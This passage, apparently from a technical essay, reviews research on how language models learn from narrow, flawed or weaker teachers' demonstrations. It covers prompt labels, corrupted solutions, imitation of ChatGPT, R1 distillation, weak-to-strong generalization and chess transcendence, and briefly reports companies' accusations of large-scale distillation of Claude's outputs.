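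A model trained only on poems mostly responded to other requests in ordinary prose, although its training data contained no such responses. Such narrow training did leave small traces. A model trained on recipes opened one answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, as if starting a list of ingredients. A model trained on mathematics tended to end its answers with four hash marks and a number, as GSM8K's solutions do, but it used the full GSM8K style only when a request closely resembled a word problem.

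A model can therefore learn basic instruction following without seeing a wide range of requests or a suitable style of answer. Both still help, since every model trained on a single task won clearly less often than the same base model trained on LIMA's varied answers. Demonstrations can also be too narrow. The model trained on chess games answered almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games nearly always begin with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to predict whatever the request.

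### Three rules and no training

In their last experiment, the researchers used no demonstrations at all. They wrote a program of three rules that adjusts the base model's probabilities at every position:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a candidate next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. Each rule gives some tokens a score, and a total score of s multiplies a token's weight by eˢ before the rescaling.

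The first rule makes the model more likely to stop by steadily raising the score of the token that ends the answer from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers the scores of "I", "We", "should" and the angle bracket used in the prompt's formatting, and slightly raises those of the exclamation mark and some layout symbols. The third subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already in the answer, which multiplies each one's weight by about 0.22. According to Hewitt's blog post, base models otherwise tend to run on, repeat the prompt's formatting or write evasions like "I don't know", and follow one sensible sentence with variations on it.

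With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, slightly more than it won after the best single-task training. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the first, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. The rules contain no information about recipes, poems or US states, so the base model must have supplied all the content.

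This shows that a crude adjustment can have part of the effect of full tuning, but not that demonstrations are useless. The answers were coherent, but many of them weren't good, and none of the models in these experiments matched the fully tuned one. The win rates also come from an AI judge, so they are weak evidence of whether the answers were true.

### Wrong labels in prompts

The training texts in these experiments were good. The poems were real, many of them famous, and the LIMA answers came from careful people. The results therefore suggest that demonstrations can work when they are narrow or incomplete, but they are not evidence that false demonstrations would work.

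In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) prompted language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters with 16 solved examples of a task, such as sentences labeled by sentiment, followed by a new case. Replacing the examples' labels with random ones generally lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Even examples with only wrong labels usually worked much better than no examples, although they lowered GPT-J's classification performance by nearly 10 points compared with correct labels.

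Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with text from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the standard way of reading off a prediction. Examples with only sentences or only labels were generally no better than no examples. The models had apparently learned from the examples what sort of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. They had already learned in pretraining which answer belonged with which sentence. Min and colleagues point out that examples of this kind may not help with a task if the model did not learn that pairing in pretraining.

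This fits the third premise well, but within limits. On a dataset of financial news, GPT-J performed nearly 14 points worse with random labels. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversing the labels, so that every positive example is labeled negative, substantially lowered classification performance. A prompt also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas training on thousands of wrong answers could alter the model much more.

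### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged full-length solutions and then trained on them. Their student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes long solutions in which it checks its work, doubts itself and tries other approaches. The researchers collected 4,618 of its correct solutions to mathematics problems and altered them in various ways. For one further training set, they collected the same number of solutions that had reached a wrong answer. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

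| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps in shuffled order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

(The paper gives 56.7% for the untrained student, but the four scores behind that figure average 54.2%.)

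Wrong answers reduced the gain from training by only about a quarter, while shuffling the steps reduced it by more than four-fifths. A student trained on shuffled steps opened over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Training on short reference solutions to mathematics problems, which were correct but left out the checking and backtracking, also did harm, lowering the student's average to about 44%.

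Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters much more than its content. That seems right for this experiment, but a solution with a wrong final answer may still have mostly correct steps. The student was also already instruction-tuned, and the teacher was the better reasoner, so the experiment did not test a base model learning from a weaker teacher.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, came closer by using mostly base models as students. They had Qwen3-4B, a small tuned model, attempt each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times. This produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, and they trained separate students on each set. On five mathematics tests, students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones.

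The students even improved on the training problems. The base version of Qwen3-4B scored about 13% on these problems before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions, and 34.6% after training only on wrong ones. If it had simply copied the wrong answers, its score should have dropped. However, the teacher's success rate was about 46%, so the students were still learning from a stronger model.

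Two other papers report that flawed solutions can be better training data than correct ones. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 solutions gave 50.0% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 43.3% for training on only the 421 correct ones. But the full set was more than twice as large, and filtering had mainly removed long attempts at hard problems, so the errors themselves may not have helped. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can teach reasoning better than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this to model-written text being closer to what the student would write anyway. If so, a weak teacher from the same family as the student may have an advantage over a human expert with a very different style.

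### Random errors and systematic errors

Errors can be common and still teach a student very little. What matters is whether they follow a pattern.

Imagine two sets of 1,000 answers to questions about prices, each with 200 wrong answers. In one set, the teacher's errors are random slips, such as a miscopied digit or a missed carry, and can occur on any kind of question. In the other set, all 200 errors are on questions about a price that rises by some percentage and then falls by the same percentage. The teacher always gives the original price as the answer, although $100 raised by 20% and then cut by 20% is $96.

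Both teachers are right 80% of the time. To minimize its loss, a student has to match how often each answer follows each kind of question. If the teacher's errors are random slips, the student does this by giving the right answer a probability of about 0.8 and spreading the rest over many wrong ones. The right answer is still the most likely one for every question, so a student that always gives its most likely answer could score 100%. If the teacher makes the percentage error, the student minimizes its loss by repeating the teacher's false rule, and it scores 80%. If the strong ceiling is 100%, the first student recovers the whole performance gap and the second recovers none of it.

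A strong student that already understands percentages may be slow to learn the false rule. But all 200 examples push it in the same direction, whereas the effects of random slips vary in direction and largely cancel out.

How much random error a student could tolerate depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a share p of the answers to some kind of question is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. With k options in total, the right answer is still the most common one as long as

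1 − p > p / (k − 1), or equivalently p < (k − 1) / k

The limit is 50% with two options and about 92% with twelve. If all the errors fall on the same wrong option, the limit is 50% however many options there are. For the rising and falling prices, p is 1, so the teacher's good answers to other questions offer no protection.

The same reasoning probably explains the sudden collapse in Li and colleagues' results. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), and each wrong digit about 7%. When all the digits are random, the ten digits are equally common, so the student can only learn to write digits at random.

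*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar tolerance in small models that learn to add long numbers. The researchers added 19-digit sums to a training set of shorter ones and replaced some of the new answers with random numbers of the same length. The model still performed well with up to 80% of those answers random. Errors that imitated the models' own, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more harm than random numbers, as did the models' actual wrong answers when the two sets were about equally accurate.

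The models memorized many individual mistakes, and their accuracy on those training sums fell as training continued. They often still solved longer sums. A model can apparently memorize a wrong answer without learning a wrong rule from it.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error at the same rate. They trained a small classifier to choose among options, such as which department should handle a support request. Changing 20% of the training labels to random wrong options lowered its score by 3.4 percentage points, while changing 20% always to the same plausible wrong option lowered it by 7.4. They tested each kind of error in only one run, on a model that doesn't write text, and used the test data to choose the plausible options, which may exaggerate the difference.

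The clearest evidence of harm to a base model that writes its own solutions comes from Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They trained OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions into which they had inserted one type of error, such as multiplying instead of dividing or leaving out a step. They made three versions of each damaged set: one with faulty reasoning and the wrong answer that followed from it, one with faulty reasoning but the correct final answer, and one with correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. As the share of damaged solutions rose from zero to 100%, average accuracy with two attempts per problem fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. All six types of error lowered accuracy, though inserting a random number lowered it more slowly than the others. The most harmful version kept the correct reasoning and changed only the final number, an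 error that is easy to learn and does a lot of damage on a test that checks only that number.

The pattern of errors may partly explain why these results look so different from Yu and colleagues' 97.7%. In each of Misra and colleagues' fully damaged sets, every error came from the same type of change, made always to the first equation or always to the last. Yu and colleagues' wrong solutions contained whatever errors the teacher happened to make, and repeated attempts at a problem probably didn't all fail in the same way. Neither paper tests this explanation, and Misra and colleagues also used a smaller student.

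The damage was largely reversible. Misra and colleagues then trained the same models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and accuracy returned to about 60%, almost regardless of how bad the demonstrations had been. In another test, they trained the base model on eight tiny examples with false sums, like "655 + 115 = 26". After reinforcement learning it reached 69.30%, compared with 35.00% for a model that had seen no demonstrations. Part of this gain may come from the model writing its answer in the place the scoring program checked. Even so, the model learned the form of an answer from false demonstrations and could still learn the mathematics. However, the reinforcement learning relied on correct answers, which a developer with only a weak teacher may not have.

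Without such a repair stage, the share of false answers matters. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, varied that share in an instruction-tuning dataset and found it closely related to scores on various benchmarks. Further training recovered only some of the lost performance.

Many of a weak teacher's errors are likely to be systematic, because they come from the same gaps in the model. A teacher that misunderstands percentages will get most questions about them wrong, often in the same way, and students trained on weak labels pick up some of their teacher's mistakes. A developer can't tell from the teacher's overall accuracy how many of its errors are systematic, but could get a rough idea by asking it the same question several times in different words. Keeping only the most common answer will remove many of the wrong answers that vary, but it will keep those that agree, which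 are also the errors a student can most easily learn.

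## What imitating stronger chatbots showed

Much of the evidence that demonstrations pass on style rather than ability comes from the opposite arrangement, training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. In early 2023, ChatGPT was well ahead of any model that outsiders could download and train. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's parameters secret, but anyone could collect its answers and use them to train a smaller model, called an imitation model.

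### The imitation models of 2023

Within weeks of LLaMA's release in February 2023, several groups had trained it on chatbot answers. Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 demonstrations written by an OpenAI model, while Vicuna and Koala were trained largely on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 as a judge and reported that their model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Claims like this persuaded many people in the technology industry that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

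Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether this was true. Seven of the eight researchers had worked on Koala. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

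About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, and they rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. But the workers could easily miss factual errors, and the researchers had left out coding requests because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers. In one example, the imitation model explained how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Its explanation was completely wrong, even though it had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just like ChatGPT's.

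The researchers then used tests with known answers: MMLU, HumanEval (programming), and Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia). Training on the main dataset didn't improve accuracy on any of them, and adding more of the same data sometimes lowered it. Using a larger base model raised accuracy.

The imitation models did, however, learn ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. An authoritative tone took even less training. GPT-4 rated 57% of plain LLaMA's answers as authoritative, and 99% after 20 million tokens.

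Training for one specific task worked better. The researchers trained models on 6,000 short trivia questions and answers that ChatGPT made up in the style of Natural Questions. The table gives scores on the real Natural Questions test, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | No imitation data | Broad conversations | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

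Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one behavior is much more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do. That seems right, but the trivia probably didn't teach the students many of the facts they needed, since 6,000 questions can't cover much of Wikipedia. The test also counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a short reference answer, so the students may mostly have learned to reply with just a name or a date.

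The lower scores after broad training may have a similar cause. A model that has learned to answer in paragraphs will fail such a test even if its paragraph contains the right name. The researchers suspect a conflict between the conversational data and the tests. The paper is inconsistent about whether the test prompt included solved examples, which would have reduced this problem. If this explanation is right, both kinds of training mainly changed how the students used knowledge they already had.

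This fits the researchers' view that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and a modest amount of later training helps extract it. They also warn that if a better model's answers contain facts the student doesn't know, training on them may teach the student to make up facts of that kind. A strong student with a weak teacher should have less of this problem, because it already knows most of what the teacher knows.

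### Reasoning models as teachers

The 2023 result no longer holds for mathematics. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1. The company also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It used only supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. These are some of the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* reports, as percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

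| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did far worse on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Part of the 2023 finding therefore still seems to hold. A small model can learn to work through a problem from a stronger model's solutions, but it picks up much less of the stronger model's knowledge.

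It is harder to tell whether the students gained a new ability or began to use one they already had. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model without R1's solutions, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the student of the same size scored 72.6%. Even when the most common of 64 answers to each problem was used, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored only 60.0%. The student therefore learned something from R1's solutions that the other model had not learned from reinforcement learning.

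The amount of data may also matter. If R1's samples averaged even 2,000 tokens, they totaled 1.6 billion, over ten times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used. But *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, by Hu, Lu and colleagues, reports that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) notably improved a base model's reasoning with fewer than 920 examples. That few examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, so elicitation is the more likely explanation in that case.

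Among other things, the students learn a style of writing. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), which seems to be an earlier version of the same study, found that a distilled model often wrote words like "wait" and "maybe", while a model trained only by reinforcement learning almost never did.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested how much of the benefit comes from this style. They collected about 18,000 correct solutions from R1 and the same number from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. A prompt told GPT-4o to restate the problem, explore, check and sum up, and to use phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check". The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on each set. They also made a version of GPT-4o's solutions that ended in wrong answers, and a version of R1's data with only the questions and answers. These are the scores on MATH-500:

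| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| R1's solutions | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o's solutions in R1's style | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| The same, with wrong final answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| R1's data without the reasoning | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |

Training on GPT-4o's solutions gave the two smaller students about nine-tenths of the gain they got from R1's, and the largest student about half. GPT-4o was much weaker than R1 at math. On AIME 2024, it solved only 5 of the 30 problems with the same prompt. The Qwen student trained on its solutions solved 14, up from 5 before training. A student can outperform its teacher this way, but the researchers had an answer key and kept only GPT-4o's correct solutions, which a developer with a weak teacher can't always do.

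Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone is enough. Even the solutions with wrong answers contained correct reasoning up to the answer. "Style" is also a slightly misleading word for what the students learned. They learned habits such as checking a calculation, which helps a model get the right answer if it can do the calculation, whereas the lists and confident tone that LLaMA picked up from ChatGPT don't help a model remember a fact. This probably explains much of the difference between the results from 2023 and 2025.

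Students don't always learn when to use these habits. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that the reasoning models used as teachers wrote more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. It also reports that the distilled students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning but lost this link with difficulty.

### What companies say about their rivals

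Gudibande and colleagues considered imitation only a moderate concern for companies, but by 2026 some companies were treating it as a serious threat. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they had targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools, and that their recent progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

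In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say it made development much faster and cheaper. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defenses had reduced the amount of data collected through distillation by around 90 to 99 percent.

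These accusations suggest that experienced developers find a stronger model's answers very valuable, but they are weak evidence about what the answers teach. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports. The post doesn't compare models trained with and without Claude's answers. It also describes uses other than demonstrations, such as having Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Distillation is also common in the industry. Anthropic calls it legitimate when companies use it on their own models, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

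### When the strongest model is not the best teacher

If students mainly learned ability from their teachers, the strongest teacher should usually be the best one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, using 20 teachers and, as students, five base models of roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. For the main comparison, each teacher answered the same 100,000 instructions. The researchers trained each student on one teacher's answers and scored it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers.

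Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version for almost every student. Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B. In another comparison, a single 4-billion-parameter student averaged 5.7% after training on GPT-4's answers, 14.9% after training on the smaller Gemma model's, and 16.2% after training on Qwen2.5-72B's.

Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's students scored badly because GPT-4 writes shorter answers, which the judges like less. The scores therefore don't show that these students knew less, and may reflect the AI judges' taste in style more than how capable each teacher made its students.

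But the researchers also found that students tended to do better with a teacher from their own model family. They attribute this to how well the answers fit the student, which they measure by the student's average loss on the answers before training. A low loss means the answers resemble what the student might have written. A score that combined this loss with a rating of the answers' quality was better than almost all the alternatives at predicting which teachers would work best.

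Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, studied fit using mathematics problems, which have right answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B try 100,000 problems eight times each and kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 it could solve. GPT-5.2 then edited these solutions to repair flaws and also wrote its own for the same problems. The researchers trained the small model on each set and averaged its scores on five tests.

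They trained either with the standard loss or with a variant that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token. The table also shows perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the student is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Training solutions | Perplexity | Standard loss | Weighted loss |
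|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 1.52 | 22.74% | 37.06% |
| The student's own, edited by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 19.60% | 34.06% |
| Published solutions | 1.89 | 16.72% | 31.28% |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 23.26% | 30.02% |

With the weighted loss, training on the solutions that best fit the student gave the best results, even though an automatic grader rated the student's own solutions lowest in quality. Qian and colleagues conclude that fit can matter more than quality.

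But the weighted loss favors this conclusion because it makes the student learn less from text it finds unlikely. A token with a probability of 0.1 normally contributes 2.3 to the loss, but only 0.23 after weighting. With the standard loss, training on GPT-5.2's own solutions worked slightly better than training on the student's, although the paper says the student's were better with both methods. GPT-5.2's edits lowered the student's score by about 3 points with either method, which is a more convincing result.

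Better reasoning did help when the student didn't also have to learn an unfamiliar style. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to correct the reasoning but keep the student's way of writing, the score rose from 34.06% to 38.21%, higher than with the unedited solutions. With a large Qwen model as the editor, it reached 39.12%.

Qian and colleagues tested only small models on mathematics, so the effect may be weaker in a large student. Answers that fit the student also need to be correct. The student's own solutions worked well after the researchers removed the wrong ones.

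### Gaining an ability and losing one

In the imitation results, LLaMA learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. This doesn't show that a strong student would learn a weak teacher's style without its ignorance, because it is much easier to perform below one's ability than above it. A chess grandmaster, for example, can play like a beginner on request.

A student can learn to answer questions it couldn't answer before only if the demonstrations supply the knowledge it lacks. Getting a question wrong takes no new knowledge, because the student only has to switch to another answer to which it already assigns some probability. A strong model's pretraining data includes many common misconceptions, so a weak teacher doesn't have to teach it the wrong answers.

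A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a student gives the right answer to one question 90% of the time and a popular wrong answer the other 10%. If training makes the wrong answer 20 times as likely relative to the right one, the odds of a right answer fall from 9:1 to 9:20, or a probability of about 31%. Now suppose the student knows almost nothing about another question and gives the right answer once in a million attempts. If training makes that answer 20 times as likely, the student still gives it only once in 50,000 attempts.

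Demonstrations could teach the second answer by stating it, but that would add only one fact, while a general habit can affect thousands of questions. A habit can help, as when a student learns to check its work, or do harm, as when it learns to answer like someone who knows less. The improvements from R1's solutions are only partly encouraging for training on weak teachers' answers, because a student that can learn how to approach problems from a good teacher may also learn bad habits from a poor one.

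A student's scores can fall even when its teacher is stronger. LLaMA 7B's score on Natural Questions fell from 17 to 10 after training on conversations with ChatGPT, which scored 31. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar effect in newer models. Qwen models did worse at mathematics after training on everyday chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger models. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference. The post's tentative explanation is that the students picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning from their teachers.

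Another experiment in the post shows that a student can score lower at mathematics without losing the ability. The researchers trained a student on a mixture of its own answers and another model's, with a different label in the prompt for each. The student did worse at mathematics with the label for the other model's answers, but as well as before with the label for its own. Without labels, a small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the lost performance. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't fully recover after training that changed all its parameters, so some of the ability may sometimes be lost.

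These students were already instruction-tuned, and a base model may react differently because it doesn't have a settled way of answering requests. Still, the results show that performance can drop even when neither the student nor the teacher lacks knowledge.

The imitation research therefore supports the first two premises of the argument for weak teachers, that a strong base model already has the ability and that a little training can teach it what kind of answer to give. Demonstrations quickly changed how models answered but did little to make up for knowledge a weak base model lacked. The fourth premise, that the student will keep using its own knowledge rather than the teacher's, remains open. Gudibande and colleagues couldn't have tested it, because ChatGPT knew more than any of their students.

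## Why a student may copy its teacher's mistakes

Instruction tuning does not require a student to keep using its own knowledge. The loss is computed the same way for true and false answers, so a student with the lowest possible loss behaves exactly like the teacher. If the fourth premise is true, the reason must be in another part of the process.

### The student with the lowest loss

Let T(y | x) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y to instruction x, and S(y | x) the probability that the student gives the same answer. Over a very large number of the teacher's answers to x, the student's average loss is

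− Σ T(y | x) log S(y | x) = H(T) + KL(T ‖ S)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. H(T) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its answers are, and training the student can't change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of T(y | x) log [T(y | x) / S(y | x)]. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing the student's divergence from the teacher.

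A weak teacher might attribute the phases of the Moon to the Earth's shadow 70% of the time and explain them correctly 30% of the time. If the student starts out giving the correct explanation 90% of the time, its loss on the teacher's answers is −0.7 ln 0.1 − 0.3 ln 0.9, or about 1.64. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, and the student can reach it only by giving the correct explanation 30% of the time. With enough of these answers and enough training, the student will usually give the wrong explanation.

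Burns and colleagues likewise say of their own method that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should make a student imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. Yet their students nearly always outperformed their teachers. A student can do this if it fits the teacher's answers imperfectly, or if the developer changes, after training, how the student picks an answer.

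### Choosing the most likely answer

A trained model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the developer decides how to choose among them. Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the probabilities as they are. A lower temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token.

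Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a student can beat its teachers. In their idealized setting, each answer comes from one of several teachers, chosen at random, and the student fits the answers perfectly. The student's probabilities are then the average of the teachers', so at a temperature of 1 its expected score is also their average and can't exceed the best teacher's. At a low temperature, the student in effect takes a majority vote, which can score higher than any single teacher.

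Suppose two teachers take a test with ten options per question. Each is always right on its own half of the test and guesses at random on the other half, so each scores 55%. A student that imitates both equally gives the right answer a probability of 55% on every question and each wrong answer 5%. It scores 55% if it samples from these probabilities, but 100% if it always picks the most likely answer. Systematic errors remove this gain, because if each teacher always gives the same wrong answer to a question instead of guessing, the right and wrong answers tie at 50%.

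Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on records of human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than the best players in its data. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, while a 1500-rated player's mistakes are less varied, so good moves are less likely to outnumber them. In the common positions in their data, the stronger players' moves varied less, which supports this explanation.

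A student trained on a single weak teacher has fewer differing answers to vote among. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from the student at a low temperature also helps when its one teacher sometimes guesses at random, but many developers already generate the teacher's answers at a low temperature. Burns and colleagues used a temperature of zero for their chess labels. This removes much of the teacher's randomness before training but leaves its systematic errors.

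This kind of gain also has little to do with the fourth premise, because the chess models learned all their chess from the games and had no other knowledge of it to use. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only the removal of errors, not new reasoning. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lists this "skill denoising" as one of three ways to surpass the sources of the training data, along with skill selection and skill generalization. To use what it learned in pretraining, a student has to fit the teacher's answers imperfectly, departing from them where they are wrong.

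### Stopping before the student fits too well

Burns and colleagues found that when a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy at predicting people's choices between chatbot replies often rose and then fell, well before it had been through the training data once. The student was getting better at predicting its teacher, including the teacher's errors. It can't simply have been memorizing examples, because it hadn't seen any of them twice.

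To measure how much copying the teacher's mistakes hurts the student, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested stopping training when the student scored best against correct labels. The paper calls this "cheating", because a developer who needs a weak teacher won't have those labels. It raised the share of the performance gap recovered by around 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. A developer could instead stop when the student best predicts weak labels held back from training, but this gained only about 5 of the 15 points on the language tasks. Adding a confidence term, which reinforces the student's own predictions, also reduced the harm from the teacher's mistakes. With this term, stopping at the best point added only about 5 points on the language tasks where the gap between student and teacher was large.

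A second measurement was how often the student and teacher gave the same answer. Suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The student gives the same answer as the teacher on 67 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 that the teacher got wrong. It is right on the other 12, so it gets 67 + 12 = 79 right, which is 9 more than the teacher and closes 30% of the teacher's gap to a perfect score. But it agrees with the teacher on 85 questions, more than the teacher got right, and repeats 60% of the teacher's mistakes. Some of this overlap may occur because certain questions are hard for both.

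In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students' agreement with their teachers was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy. Surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though a larger model has more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

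This is probably the best evidence for the fourth premise in their paper, but it comes mainly from tasks where the teacher's answer is a single choice. A written answer gives the student hundreds of tokens to copy, so the student could learn a teacher's habits from far fewer written answers than labels. It could also learn general habits that aren't present in yes-or-no labels, such as naming a film star whenever a question about a film is too hard.

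### A pirate who gets the facts wrong

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher that had something useful to teach but was unreliable on facts. They prompted Falcon-7B, a weak chatbot, to answer questions as a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it greeted its "hearties" and named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. They then trained GPT-3.5 on answers like this, hoping it would learn to talk like a pirate while keeping its own knowledge of films.

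GPT-3.5 learned the persona, but it also did worse on ordinary requests. Before training, it answered a request for words that rhyme with "instruct" with "conduct", "construct" and others. Afterwards, it replied in pirate dialect that it would be instructing the user to find the rhymes, and gave none. This is a single hand-picked example, and GPT-3.5 was already an assistant, not a base model. The model could presumably still rhyme, but it seems to have learned a way of responding that leaves the request unanswered.

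The paper also gives a mathematical model of why this happens. A question is a list of numbers x, and an answer is a single number y. The strong model contains several concepts, such as an ordinary assistant and a pirate. Each concept k has a rule β_k, a list of weights that turns a question into an answer, plus some noise. All the rules have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Before fine-tuning, the strong model uses concept k with probability α_k. The developer wants the model to always use one concept, k\*, here a pirate who gets the facts right.

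The weak teacher always uses the right concept, but in a corrupted form, β_w. The overlap between the corrupted rule and the correct one, β_k\* · β_w, lies between 0 and 1. The student fits the teacher's answers, while a penalty of strength η holds it close to the original strong model. The penalty stands for the fact that fine-tuning is usually short and often changes only some of the parameters. On average, the trained student's rule is

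β_student = [1/(1 + η)] β_w + [η/(1 + η)] β_s

where β_s is the average of the strong model's rules, weighted by their probabilities. Proposition 3.2 in the paper gives a lower limit for the student's error:

error ≥ [1/(1 + η)]² ε_w² + [η/(1 + η)]² ε_s² + [η/(1 + η)²] (1 − α_k\*)(1 − β_k\* · β_w)

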